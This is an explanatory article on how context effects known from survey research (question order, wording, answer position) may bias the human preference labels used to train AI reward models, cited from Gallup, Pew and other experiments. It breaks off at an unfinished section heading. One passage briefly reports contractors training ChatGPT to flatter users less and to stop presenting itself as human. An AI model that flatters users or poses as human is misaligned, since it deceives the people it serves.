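# Context Effects in Human Preference Data: Lessons from Survey Methodology

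## How preference data are collected, and why the task resembles a survey

Preference data are human judgments of model responses that developers collect to train or evaluate AI models. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. This makes the model fluent but not helpful, and nobody has managed to write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers ask people to judge the model's responses. In the most common task, the pairwise comparison, a person (the annotator) reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Many thousands of these judgments then shape how the model answers its users.

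Survey researchers have used a similar instrument for much longer, and they know that answers shift with the order of the questions, their wording and whatever the respondent has just been thinking about, even when what is being judged stays the same. Such a shift is called a context effect. Preference data may be susceptible to context effects too, and how susceptible depends a good deal on the work annotators do.

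### From prompt to trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual routine. The developer has a recent version of its own model write two or more responses to a prompt. An annotator then marks a preference, often on a graded scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in its early work, has no option for a tie, so the annotator must favor one response. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred. They may also collect ratings, which score single responses on a fixed scale such as 1 to 5, but they mostly train on the comparisons.

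The resulting label is relative. Lambert points out that both responses can be wrong, in which case the annotator picks the less wrong one. Developers usually hire an outside vendor to collect the labels. The two agree on long written instructions, and the vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. A small contract costs about half a million dollars, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones.

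*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes one such operation, based on leaked OpenAI documents. Hundreds of contractors read prompts from real ChatGPT users. For each prompt, they summarize what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of responses. The instructions ask for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", which leaves a fair amount to the contractor's judgment.

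Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, which learns to give any response a single score. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. (Some methods skip the reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly.) Annotators take no part in this last stage, but if something about their screens or schedules biased the labels, the scores can carry that bias into training.

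As of late 2026, human comparisons are one of several sources of training signal. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or in a poem whose every sentence must start with the letter g, developers can build the preferred and rejected responses automatically. Language models also do much of the judging. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe them as widely used for work that human annotators used to do. According to Lambert, the leading developers have not made public how they mix human and AI judgments in their newest models.

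People still judge the things that a program cannot easily check. The contractors in Cox's report train ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop presenting itself as human, and Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. The contractors' screen sometimes shows a summary of a user's past requests, presumably so they can judge whether a response suits that user. Human comparisons are also used to evaluate models, as on Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two models and may declare a tie. Using AI judges does not remove the survey problem. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, list a preference for the first option among the biases that language models share with people.

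### Turning choices into scores

A reward model has to get from "A beat B" to a number for each response. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that makes the chance of preferring A to B a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Writing r(A) and r(B) for the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that annotators choose A 50 per cent of the time. If A scores 0.405 higher than B, then exp(−0.405) is about 0.667, and 1 / 1.667 is 0.60, so the prediction rises to 60 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both does not change it.

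Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how training adjusts the reward model's parameters to maximize the product of the probabilities it assigns to the annotators' actual choices. If annotators split 60 to 40 on a pair, the best-fitting reward gap is 0.405.

The formula assumes that, once the prompt is fixed, the chance of a label depends only on the two responses. It has no term for context, such as which response was on the left, what the annotator had just read, how the question was worded or how late it was in the shift. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but something in the surroundings leads 60 per cent of annotators to pick A. A reward model that fits those labels exactly will score A 0.405 higher than B, just as it would if 60 per cent of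 annotators really preferred A.

The formula also satisfies Luce's axiom, under which adding or removing a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people may well not choose so coherently. The refinements they describe mostly deal with unreliability. One multiplies the score gap by a coefficient for the annotator's precision; at a coefficient of 0.5, the gap of 0.405 predicts about 55 per cent instead of 60. Another assumes that annotators follow the formula nine times in ten and otherwise choose at random, which gives 59 per cent. Both corrections move the prediction towards an even split, but context effects usually push annotators towards one particular response, which neither correction can represent.

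### What happens in the annotator's head

Suppose a user asks why their sourdough keeps coming out flat. Response A names one likely cause, a weak starter, and explains how to test for it. Response B lists seven possible causes in bullet points. An annotator is then asked on screen which response is more helpful.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) wrote *Position* to bring survey methods to machine-learning researchers. In it, they borrow survey psychology's account of how people answer questions, which has four steps: comprehension, retrieval, integration, and mapping to an answer.

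The first step is comprehension, in which the annotator decides what "helpful" means. If the previous question asked about factual accuracy, they may still be thinking about accuracy, and this may influence how they interpret the word. Or they may decide that "helpful" must mean something other than accuracy, because they have already answered a question about that.

Next they recall what they know about bread and what the guidelines said about lists. They remember recent material most easily, so A's diagnosis will convince an annotator more if the previous pair was about feeding a starter than if it was about tax returns.

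Annotators then have to combine their judgments into one choice, weighing one good explanation against seven thin ones. Their sense of how long is too long can depend on what they have just read. A is a relief after an hour of rambling responses, but B may look generous after an hour of one-line responses.

Finally, the annotator converts their preference into one of the available answers. Someone who slightly prefers A can choose "tie" on a five-point scale but not on an eight-point one. Eckman and colleagues add that people also return to earlier steps. An annotator who notices a box for "formatting problems" beneath the two responses may reread the bullet points more critically.

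Context can affect answers in so many ways because people often form an opinion only when someone asks for it. Eckman and colleagues regard opinion questions in surveys as especially vulnerable for this reason. Kaufmann and colleagues note that preference-learning methods typically assume people have stable preferences before they are queried, while psychological research indicates that people often construct their preferences during the query. This seems right for most comparisons of chatbot responses, since annotators rarely have a settled view of the two responses before they are asked to compare them.

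In survey research, an order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of questions, items or answer options. An annotator shows an order effect if they prefer the plainer of two poems at the start of a session but would have preferred the ornate one at the end. A framing effect is a change in answers between wordings that ask for the same thing. For example, "Which response is safer?" and "Which response is more dangerous?" should produce opposite answers. If they don't, the wording has changed some annotators' answers.

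Context can shift a judgment in either direction. Assimilation moves it towards the surrounding material, as when an annotator who has just read five confidently false responses distrusts a sixth that is correct. A contrast effect moves the judgment away from that material, so a correct but mediocre sixth response looks excellent after the same five. Because the same context can plausibly produce either effect, knowing that context matters is not enough to determine which way to correct for it.

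Satisficing means saving effort by giving a good-enough answer when careful thought might lead to a different one. An annotator who skims both responses and picks the longer one is satisficing. Eckman and colleagues recount that survey respondents take more shortcuts as the questionnaire gets longer, and that they tend not to read instructions, particularly when they think they already know what the question means. Some choose the answer in the same position every time, which in a comparison task would mean always clicking the left-hand response. People can also take shortcuts because a judgement is difficult, not just because they are lazy. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work by Hosking and colleagues which found that people judging language models favour assertive responses over factual ones, because facts are hard to check without outside help.

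In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), contractors paid to annotate described colleagues losing their jobs for letting an AI do the task. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, reported either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst response, the latter being sabotage rather than satisficing. These few anonymous accounts show that such behaviour happens but not how often.

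### How far the survey analogy goes

Eckman and colleagues compare annotation to a web survey. Both present a prompt and a closed set of answers, and an annotation task can be factual (is there a bicycle in this photo?) or a matter of opinion (which response is most helpful?). They argue that both kinds of data collection need answers that capture what each person really judges, and participants who reflect the relevant population. If annotators go through the same mental steps as survey respondents, the errors that survey researchers have catalogued should appear in labels, and some of the remedies should work there too.

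This argument is meant to motivate testing, and it comes with hypotheses and an account of where evidence is missing. In the clearest experiments available to support it, people flagged tweets as hateful or offensive. In one, splitting two questions across separate screens raised the share of tweets flagged and improved the models trained on the labels. Flagging a tweet, however, is a fairly different task from choosing between two chatbot responses.

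Checking the hypotheses on real preference data is also harder than it should be, because outsiders usually cannot find out what an annotator saw just before a given comparison. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. Eckman and colleagues call on developers to publish their instructions and question wording, as many American polling firms have agreed to do.

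The analogy with surveys has limits, first because annotation is more repetitive. Survey respondents answer a fixed set of different questions, while annotators do nearly the same task over and over, often until they choose to stop. Fatigue and practice can therefore have larger effects, so an annotator's hundredth comparison may be more careful than the first or much less careful. A classic survey experiment tests how one earlier question affects a later one, whereas an annotator's judgment can be affected by all the earlier items in a session.

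Surveys also mostly ask people about themselves, while annotators judge an external item. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) formalize this difference in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. In survey statistics, an answer is the respondent's true value plus error. In labelling, the true value belongs to the item, and the error has three parts: the item's difficulty, the annotator's standing tendencies, and situational noise such as distraction or hunger. They applied this model to 500 items for which four annotators each judged whether one sentence followed from another. The tendency to err varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least across trials (0.22).

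Judging helpfulness is more personal than judging whether one sentence follows from another. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues allow each annotator their own true answer, which makes labelling more like answering a survey. Preference data probably fall somewhere between surveys and labelling tasks with one correct answer. Context effects also don't fit neatly under situational noise, because if every annotator sees the items in the same order, the order shifts all their judgments of a given item in the same way, and the shift looks like a property of the item.

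Survey respondents typically answer once, for little or no pay, whereas annotators do the work for all or part of their living. The projects in Cox's second report can include more than ten thousand contractors. Pay and the threat of dismissal give annotators reasons to be careful that respondents lack, but also reasons to work fast. Even within one survey, respondents who learn that "yes" triggers follow-up questions start to answer "no". Annotators who do the same task every day have far more time to learn which answers take the least effort.

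Annotators also work from written guidelines, and a developer who wants a particular standard applied can coach them to follow it, whereas coaching survey respondents to agree with the sponsor would ruin a poll. In early work by Ziegler and colleagues, one source of the agreement rates collected by Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers choosing among four options agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time and with their annotators only 38 or 46 per cent, depending on the task. Stiennon and colleagues then trained annotators closely on a summarization task, gave them feedback, and reached 77 per cent agreement between researchers and annotators. Good guidelines leave annotators less to infer from context at the comprehension step, although Eckman and colleagues warn that annotators can lean too heavily on the examples in them, which makes the guidelines part of the context too.

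The most consequential difference is probably the goal. A pollster wants to know what share of a population holds a view, so if question order moves the answer by five points, the estimate is off by five points. A developer collects labels to train a reward model that predicts judgments of new responses, not to measure what share of annotators liked response A. A context effect that is unrelated to the content of the responses therefore does limited damage, because it adds noise that more labels can reduce. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues even found that discarding low-confidence labels generally did not improve the reward model. The damage is worse when the effect correlates with some feature of the text. If tired annotators pick the longer response without reading it, the reward model will learn to score longer responses higher, because it can detect length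 but not the annotators' tiredness.

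## Survey experiments on question order and wording

Survey researchers measure context effects with the split ballot, an experiment that randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question or questionnaire. The groups should therefore hold similar opinions, and any difference between their answers beyond sampling error must come from the questionnaire. Pollsters have run these experiments since the 1940s. A handful produced shifts so large that textbooks still cite them, but many more produced small shifts or none. Anyone judging how far to trust preference data needs to consider both kinds of result.

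### Two questions in either order

In the best-known case, from 1948, Hyman and Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters and let them report to their home countries. Only 37 per cent said yes, compared with 73 per cent of respondents who had just been asked whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) describe this experiment in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* and suggest that the effect depended on American opinion at the time, which was warm towards the United States and hostile to Communist countries. When Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980, the effect was considerably smaller.

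In 1947, Gallup asked 2,634 Americans whether labor unions should be free to "spend their money to help elect or defeat candidates", and asked the same about businesses. Approval of union spending was 23.2 per cent when the union question came first and 16.3 per cent when it came second. Approval of business spending was 13.3 per cent when the business question came first and 23.6 per cent when it came second. Respondents seem to have felt that they should treat both sides alike. A pollster who looked only at the answers given second would have concluded that Americans approved more of business spending than of union spending, the reverse of the result when each question came first.

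Order can also affect answers to only one question of a pair. In 1979 Schuman and Presser asked about 300 people whether the law should let a pregnant woman have an abortion "if she is married and does not want any more children". They also asked about a pregnancy with "a strong chance of serious defect in the baby". Support in the married woman's case was 60.7 per cent when that question came first and 48.1 per cent when it came second. Support in the case of a defect was nearly the same in both orders (84.0 and 83.0 per cent).

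Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe a British pair of questions with a similarly lopsided order effect. When the question about driving in general came first, 34 per cent of respondents said standards had fallen, compared with 27 per cent when it followed a question about younger drivers. The whole difference came from respondents aged 45 or older, among whom it was 12 points. Answers about younger drivers were the same in either order. Kalton and Schuman also mention an experiment in the same series with the opposite pattern, so the general question is not always the one that order affects.

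Asking people about a politician can change how they answer a later question about the country. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a poll from December 2008 in which 78 per cent of respondents were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the United States. The figure was 88 per cent among people who had just said whether they approved of President George W. Bush.

In 2002 David Moore compiled four pairs of questions from Gallup polls, and question order affected the answers to each pair differently. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the details. In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 people "Do you generally think Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy?" and the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. Fifty per cent said yes for Clinton when his name came first and 57 per cent when it came second,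 while Gore's figure fell from 68 per cent when his name came first to 60 per cent when it came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when comparing the first answers and 3 points when comparing the second. The table gives all four pairs. It leaves out respondents who did not answer yes or no (or the equivalent) to both questions, so its figures for Clinton and Gore are slightly higher than those above.

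| Question | Respondents | Yes when first | Yes when second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest and trustworthy (1997) | 879 | 53% | 59% |
| Gore honest and trustworthy | | 76% | 67% |
| Newt Gingrich honest and trustworthy (1995) | 814 | 48% | 41% |
| Bob Dole honest and trustworthy | | 69% | 71% |
| Many or almost all whites dislike blacks (1996) | 945 | 42% | 54% |
| Many or almost all blacks dislike whites | | 46% | 56% |
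| Pete Rose eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame (1999) | 968 | 66% | 54% |
| Shoeless Joe Jackson eligible | | 48% | 36% |

Answers about Clinton and Gore moved closer together, an assimilation effect. Answers about the Republicans Gingrich and Dole moved further apart, a contrast effect, although Gallup asked practically the same question about both pairs. The figures for both questions about racial hostility rose when the question was asked second, and the figures for both baseball players fell. Moore offered one example of each pattern, so the table shows which patterns occur but not how common or how large they usually are.

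The baseball pair also cannot separate the effect of answering the first question from the effect of hearing the background information that came with it. Few respondents knew the players' histories, so Gallup put a sentence before each question explaining that Rose had faced charges of gambling on games and Jackson of taking money to fix the 1919 World Series. People asked about Jackson second had therefore both heard about Rose's offence and given an opinion on it.

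### A regularity in the answers: the QQ equality

Order effects can raise or lower either answer, so one might expect the full pattern of answers to be unruly. Wang and Busemeyer found that one quantity hardly changes: the share of people who say yes to one question and no to the other. For questions A and B, writing p(A yes, B no) for the share who gave those two answers, the rule is:

p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes), with A first = p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes), with B first

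They call this the QQ equality, after their "quantum question order" model. The Clinton and Gore poll shows how it works.

| Answers | Clinton first (447 people) | Gore first (432 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Yes to Clinton, no to Gore | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| No to Clinton, yes to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| No to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Different answers to the two** | **22.1%** | **22.5%** |

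Asking about Gore first moved about seven percentage points of responses from "no to both" to "yes to both", but the share of respondents who gave different answers about the two men changed by no more than half a point. That share was 40.3 per cent in one order and 40.6 in the other for the Gingrich and Dole pair, and 17.9 and 19.8 for the racial hostility pair, a difference well within sampling error. The baseball pair clearly breaks the rule that the share is the same in both orders, with 34.2 per cent against 19.1. Wang and Busemeyer's model predicts this failure because it assumes that only answering the first question changes a respondent's state of mind before the second, and here the background sentences changed it too.

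Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, then tested the equality on national surveys with 651 to 3,006 respondents each. According to Inside Science, 66 of the 70 surveys came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup, and the equality held whenever the two questions were asked back to back. It did not hold in a survey with a third question between them.

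The model borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, where the order of two measurements can change their results. Wang does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. The model represents a respondent's beliefs as an arrow in a space of many dimensions, and each possible answer as a direction or plane in that space. The closer the arrow is to an answer, the more likely the respondent is to give it. Giving the answer moves the arrow onto it, and this new position affects the response to the next question. The equality follows from this geometry without fitting any numbers to the data, which is rare in psychology and the main reason to take the model seriously.

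However, the equality can hold even if the model is wrong. Suppose that a tenth of the people who would otherwise give different answers repeat their first answer, whichever question comes first. The share giving different answers then falls by a tenth in both orders, and the equality holds without any quantum mathematics. Such repetition would also bring the results for Clinton and Gore closer together, though it could not make both answers about racial hostility rise. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the conventional quantum formalism must be modified to accommodate order effects together with other basic properties of how people answer questions. The safest use of the equality is to check an experiment. If it clearly fails, something other than question order has probably changed.

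### Wording and the form of the answer

The classic example of a framing effect is an experiment Donald Rugg reported in 1941. When asked whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, about 54 per cent of respondents with an opinion said yes. When asked whether it should allow such speeches, about 75 per cent said no. Forbidding something and not allowing it are equivalent, but some 20 per cent of respondents would not allow a speech and yet would not forbid it.

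Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In an experiment by Schuman and Presser that Kalton and Schuman report, one group judged the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and another group judged the reverse. In the first group, 59.6 per cent blamed individuals by agreeing. Only 43.2 per cent of the second group blamed individuals, which for them meant disagreeing. The tendency to agree explains part of this 16-point gap.

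The answer options matter as much. Adding a middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 10 to 49 percentage points in the experiments that Kalton and Schuman review. In most of Schuman and Presser's cases, the added neutral answers came evenly from both sides, so the balance of opinion did not change, but it did change in two of three comparable experiments by Kalton and others. Asking people beforehand whether they had an opinion typically raised "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points.

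A list of options can also suggest answers that people would not otherwise give. When respondents chose from five things they might want in a job, 59.1 per cent picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When they answered in their own words, 21.3 per cent said anything comparable, and nearly 60 per cent gave an answer that was not on the list. Answers to factual questions can shift too. When interviewers first asked whether a family's income was above $5,000 and then worked upwards, 37.5 per cent of families reported $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7 per cent when interviewers started from $25,000 and worked down.

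Changes of format, such as adding a middle option or lengthening the list of options, can shift answers more than most changes of order do. But they are harder to interpret because they change the choice itself, and there may be no true answer that both versions should produce. Experiments that swap "forbid" for "not allow", or reverse a statement, avoid this difficulty because the two versions should produce mirror-image results.

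### When order changes how answers go together

An earlier question can change which people give which answers, even if the average doesn't change. The standard demonstrations use questions about life satisfaction. In 1988, Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The correlation between the two answers (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one) was close to zero when the general question came first and about 0.66 when the dating question did. Schwarz, Strack and Mai ran a similar experiment in 1991 with questions about marriage and life as a whole. The correlation rose from about 0.32 to 0.67 when the marriage question came first, but dropped to about 0.18 when an introduction announced both questions together.

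Schimmack and Oishi pooled the available experiments in 2005 and found that the typical effect of question order on reported life satisfaction was much smaller than in these results. Most people appear to consult roughly the same parts of their lives whichever question comes first, rather than making up an answer on the spot from whatever the questionnaire has just mentioned.

*Context Effects in the General Social Survey* (Smith, 1988) reports a milder version of the effect in a long-running American national survey that varied the context of its questions across random groups. When questions about personal finances came just before the question about banks, 30 per cent of people whose finances had improved had a great deal of confidence in banks, against 20 per cent of those who were worse off. Without those preceding questions, the figures were 18 and 21 per cent, which shows almost no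 relation.

This may be more troubling for preference data than a shift in the average. If a question about accuracy made annotators judge helpfulness largely by accuracy, a reward model trained on their labels would learn a different notion of helpfulness, even though the overall share of votes for either response might look normal.

### The order of answer options

A pairwise comparison asks for a choice between two options, so the most similar survey question is one that offers two options, such as whether unemployment or crime is the more important problem. Early experiments on the order of options had mixed results. Kalton and Schuman found that people slightly favoured the first option when they read the list. When people heard the list, they favoured the last option in some experiments and showed no order effect in others. In four experiments by Kalton and others, the first option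 received about two points more, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, proposed an explanation for why order sometimes favors early options and sometimes late ones. People who satisfice settle for the first acceptable option they think about properly. On a printed list, that is likely to be one near the top. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, each one interrupts thought about the one before, so the last gets the most attention. Krosnick and Alwin tested their predictions with a split ballot in the 1984 General Social Survey, in which respondents chose from a list of qualities that parents might want in a child. The effect of order depended on respondents' vocabulary scores, as it should if the difficulty of the task causes it.

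The largest body of evidence is for options that people hear. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from 149 Gallup telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000. In each experiment, about half the respondents heard two options in one order and half heard them in the reverse order. On average, respondents chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when it came last than when it came first. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2 per cent of the experiments, and the first option had one in only 1.8 per cent, which is no more than chance would produce.

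The average effect is small. If an effect of this size applied to two equally good responses, the one in the favoured position would win about 51.1 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would convert that into a score gap of 0.04, about a tenth of the gap it infers from a 60 to 40 split. The effect is also difficult to detect in any single experiment. The Gallup experiments had 853 respondents on average. With half of them in each group, the difference between two percentages near 50 has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a real shift of two points would usually be indistinguishable from noise.

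The effect was well above average for some questions. Holbrook and colleagues scored each question from 0 to 1 based on the number of sentences, their length and the length of the words. The effect was about 1.8 points larger for each additional 0.1 on that scale. It was also 1.9 points larger when the options were complete sentences than when they were single words. The effect grew with the number of earlier questions, but only in surveys where that number exceeded about 20. It was 2.9 points among respondents who had not finished high school and 0.6 among those with some college education.

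The question's phrasing also affected the last option's advantage, which was smaller when the question sounded complete before the options began ("How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?"). Holbrook and colleagues suspected that respondents start forming an answer in the pause between the sentences. In recordings of 71 interviews, interviewers paused slightly longer there (0.38 seconds) than between two options in a single sentence (0.32 seconds), although the difference was only marginally significant.

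Two chatbot responses are far longer than anything in a Gallup question, and an annotator may see dozens of pairs in a session. In telephone surveys, long questions and many questions in one interview both went with larger order effects. But many annotators have been to college, and they read at their own pace and can go back to the first response, which removes the interruption that is supposed to favour the last option. The Gallup average is a reasonable starting guess for the size of a position effect in preference data, but a poor guide to its direction.

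Elections offer a closer parallel, since voters read their options. A 1998 study by Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick examined Ohio elections in which the order of candidates' names varied by precinct. Candidates gained about 2.5 points on average from being listed first rather than last. The gain was larger when the ballot gave no party labels and voters had less information. The average gain is close in size to the Gallup average, but it favours the first option rather than the last.

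### How typical the famous cases are

Experiments become famous partly because their results are large, so a fair test has to repeat them or count effects across questions that were not chosen to show them. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated the experiments with the abortion pair and the pair about political spending in 14 probability samples from 12 countries, with 25,640 respondents in all.

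The abortion effect replicated very well. Asking about a birth defect first reduced support for the married woman's abortion in 13 of the 14 samples, and the drop was clearly significant in 12. The simple average over all 14 is about 10.6 points, close to the original 12.6. The drop ranged from nearly 21 points in two German samples to 3.4 in Sweden, and there was no effect in Japan. The effect appeared even in Denmark and Norway, where people approved of the two reasons equally when each came first, a result the usual explanations do not easily account for.

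The political spending effect also replicated, at about half its original size. In the four countries where unions were again more popular than businesses (the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain), support for business spending rose by 4 to 6 points when that question came second, compared with 10.3 points in 1947. In Denmark and Taiwan, where businesses were more popular, support for union spending rose when that question came second. In the German, Norwegian and Swedish samples, people had no clear preference and order made no difference. This is good evidence that the effect depends on what people think of the things they compare, and that a result from one country or decade may not hold in another.

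The order barely affected comparisons between countries. Countries with high support under one order also had high support under the other, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99 for the four questions. Survey analysts often rely on this pattern and compare groups instead of quoting absolute levels, assuming that a distortion common to everyone cancels out. Kalton and Schuman warn that this assumption sometimes fails. It would hold for preference data only if the distortion shifted all responses equally, and a bias towards one of two competing responses does not cancel out.

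The famous examples pair two closely related questions. To look at a more ordinary set, Smith examined 502 variables in the 1988 General Social Survey and 442 in 1989, many of them the same, and compared answers between groups who had been asked the questions in different contexts. After adjusting for the survey's design, about 3 per cent of the differences were significant, fewer than expected by chance. Smith then checked which of these recurred in the same direction from year to year and had a plausible cause, and judged 11 or 12 to be real. They averaged 7.5 points. The largest was 11.0 points, with fewer people saying that others can be trusted after questions about crime control. Schuman and Presser had earlier checked 113 items in a Detroit survey and found about three real effects. Together, the two studies suggest one unplanned effect in every 40 to 60 questions.

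Both numbers need careful interpretation. Small effects rarely reach significance in groups of about 500, so an average of only the significant effects will overstate the size of context effects in general. However, the survey kept related questions together in fixed blocks, which Smith points out hides the kind of effect most likely to occur. Separating related questions seems to reduce context effects, but doesn't always prevent them. Kalton and Schuman report early results in which the abortion effect disappeared once unrelated questions separated the pair. But in Smith's data, a block of questions on pornography seems to have raised the number of people who reported belonging to a church organization, even though questions about 14 other kinds of group came in between.

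Many experiments find no effect. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and the order of the questions made no detectable difference. An experiment of that size would miss an effect of two or three points more often than not, but it would have detected one about as large as the effect in the reporters experiment.

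Answers to general or vague questions tended to shift most. Smith lists many questions that call for broad judgments, such as whether people are helpful, whether officials care and how satisfying life is. Respondents could base their answers on almost any memory, and the last few questions influence which one they use. Ambiguous words such as "church" also caused problems. Answers about age, marital status and other plain facts hardly changed, and Smith expects the same of opinions that people have already settled, such as their favourite food. The annotation question "Which response is more helpful?" is both general and vague. Better-educated annotators would not necessarily be immune to these effects. The effect of option order differed greatly by education in the Gallup experiments, but Stark and colleagues found no consistent difference by education in the effects of question order.

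The table shows the best-known result for each kind of change next to the best available average or replication. Figures are differences in percentage points unless the table gives a correlation.

| What varied | Best-known result | Average or repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters questions, order | 36 (1948) | Considerably smaller in 1980 |
| Abortion questions, order | 12.6 (1979) | 10.6 on average in 14 samples (Stark and colleagues) |
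| Political spending questions, order (support for businesses) | 10.3 (1947) | 5.1 on average in the four countries that preferred unions (Stark and colleagues) |
| Surrounding questions in a general survey | 11.0 (trust in people) | 7.5 among the 11 or 12 effects judged real; most questions showed none (Smith) |
| Specific question before a general one on life satisfaction | Correlation up from about 0 to 0.66 (1988) | Much smaller (Schimmack and Oishi) |
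| "Forbid" or "not allow" | About 21 (1941) | No average given |
| Agreeing with a statement or rejecting its reverse | 16.4 | No average given |
| Two options heard in either order | No single famous case | 2.2 towards the last option, in 548 experiments (Holbrook and colleagues) |
| Candidates' names on a ballot | No single famous case | About 2.5 towards the first name (Miller and Krosnick) |

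## Theories of when earlier items pull a judgment closer or push it away

When Gallup asked whether politicians were honest, question order brought the answers about Clinton and Gore closer together and drove those about Gingrich and Dole further apart. A developer who wants to correct preference data for context needs to know beforehand which effect to expect. Three psychological theories are specific enough to help. Belief sampling describes which thoughts come to mind when a person makes a judgment. The inclusion/exclusion model describes what the person does with those thoughts, and range–frequency theory describes how the judgment becomes a point on a rating scale. The theories are largely compatible, and together they imply that earlier items should affect ratings and pairwise comparisons differently.

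### Belief sampling

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) argue in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* that respondents retrieve only a sample of their relevant beliefs, memories and feelings, and that this sample overrepresents those easiest to recall at that moment. In a similar account of opinion polls, Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most citizens carry around "a mix of only partially consistent ideas and considerations" rather than ready-made attitudes as specific as the questions.

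Tourangeau, Rasinski and Lance Rips later developed this account into the belief-sampling model, in which a judgment is the average of the considerations that come to mind. If n considerations have the scores s₁ to sₙ, then:

judgment = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose an annotator is rating a response out of 10, and three considerations come to mind with scores of 4, 5 and 6. If the judgment is their average, it is 5. If an earlier item brings to mind a fourth consideration with a score of 9, the judgment rises to 24 / 4 = 6. In general, adding a consideration with score c changes the average m of n considerations by (c − m) / (n + 1). The same 9 would have raised the judgment by only half a point if the annotator had already thought of seven considerations averaging 5.

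On this account, an earlier item matters only if it brings up something the person would otherwise have missed. Tourangeau and Rasinski therefore expect people with mixed views to be most susceptible. Committed supporters of legal abortion think of reasons to support it whatever the previous question was, and committed opponents have no such reasons to recall. People with mixed views have reasons on both sides, and the previous question can affect which ones they recall. In an experiment they ran in 1986, respondents who had answered four questions about women's rights were more supportive of legal abortion than those who had answered four about traditional values. Support among respondents who had answered neutral questions fell in between.

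In that experiment the context questions were scattered among unrelated ones. When Tourangeau and Rasinski put related questions in a block just before the target question, the effect sometimes disappeared or reversed. For example, respondents who had answered a block of questions about the government's duty to provide things like hospitals and roads became less supportive of welfare spending. Tourangeau and Rasinski suggest that people notice an obvious context and discount the thoughts it prompts.

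The opposite happened with the Monetary Control Bill, which few people had heard of. Support was 27.5 per cent when a block of questions about inflation came immediately before, 12.5 per cent after neutral questions, and 8.8 per cent when the inflation questions were scattered. Respondents apparently used the block to guess what the bill was about. Annotators may do something similar when a guideline tells them to prefer the more "harmless" response without defining the word.

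The model also applies to pairwise comparisons. Each consideration gets a positive score if it favours response A and a negative score if it favours response B. In the sourdough example, an annotator might find A's diagnosis convincing (+3) but notice that B covers more causes (−2) and is easier to scan (−1). The average is zero. If the previous pair included a confident answer that turned out to be wrong, the annotator may also worry that A commits to a single cause (−4). The average drops to −1, and the annotator prefers B. In a pair where A is clearly better, with considerations of +6, +5 and +4, the same −4 lowers the average from 5 to 2.75, and the annotator still prefers A.

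So context should change more choices when the pair is close. Finding this would be only weak evidence for belief sampling, though, because almost any theory predicts it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a shift in the score gap that turns a 50–50 split into 60–40 turns a 90–10 split into only about 93–7, whatever caused the shift.

A sharper test would compare two kinds of response pair that both split annotators evenly. In the first, the responses are nearly identical, so annotators have little reason to prefer either. In the second, one response is blunt and the other tactful, and annotators can think of strong reasons for each. Belief sampling predicts that context will affect the second, value-laden kind more, because an earlier item can bring a strong reason to mind only if the annotator has one.

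### The inclusion/exclusion model

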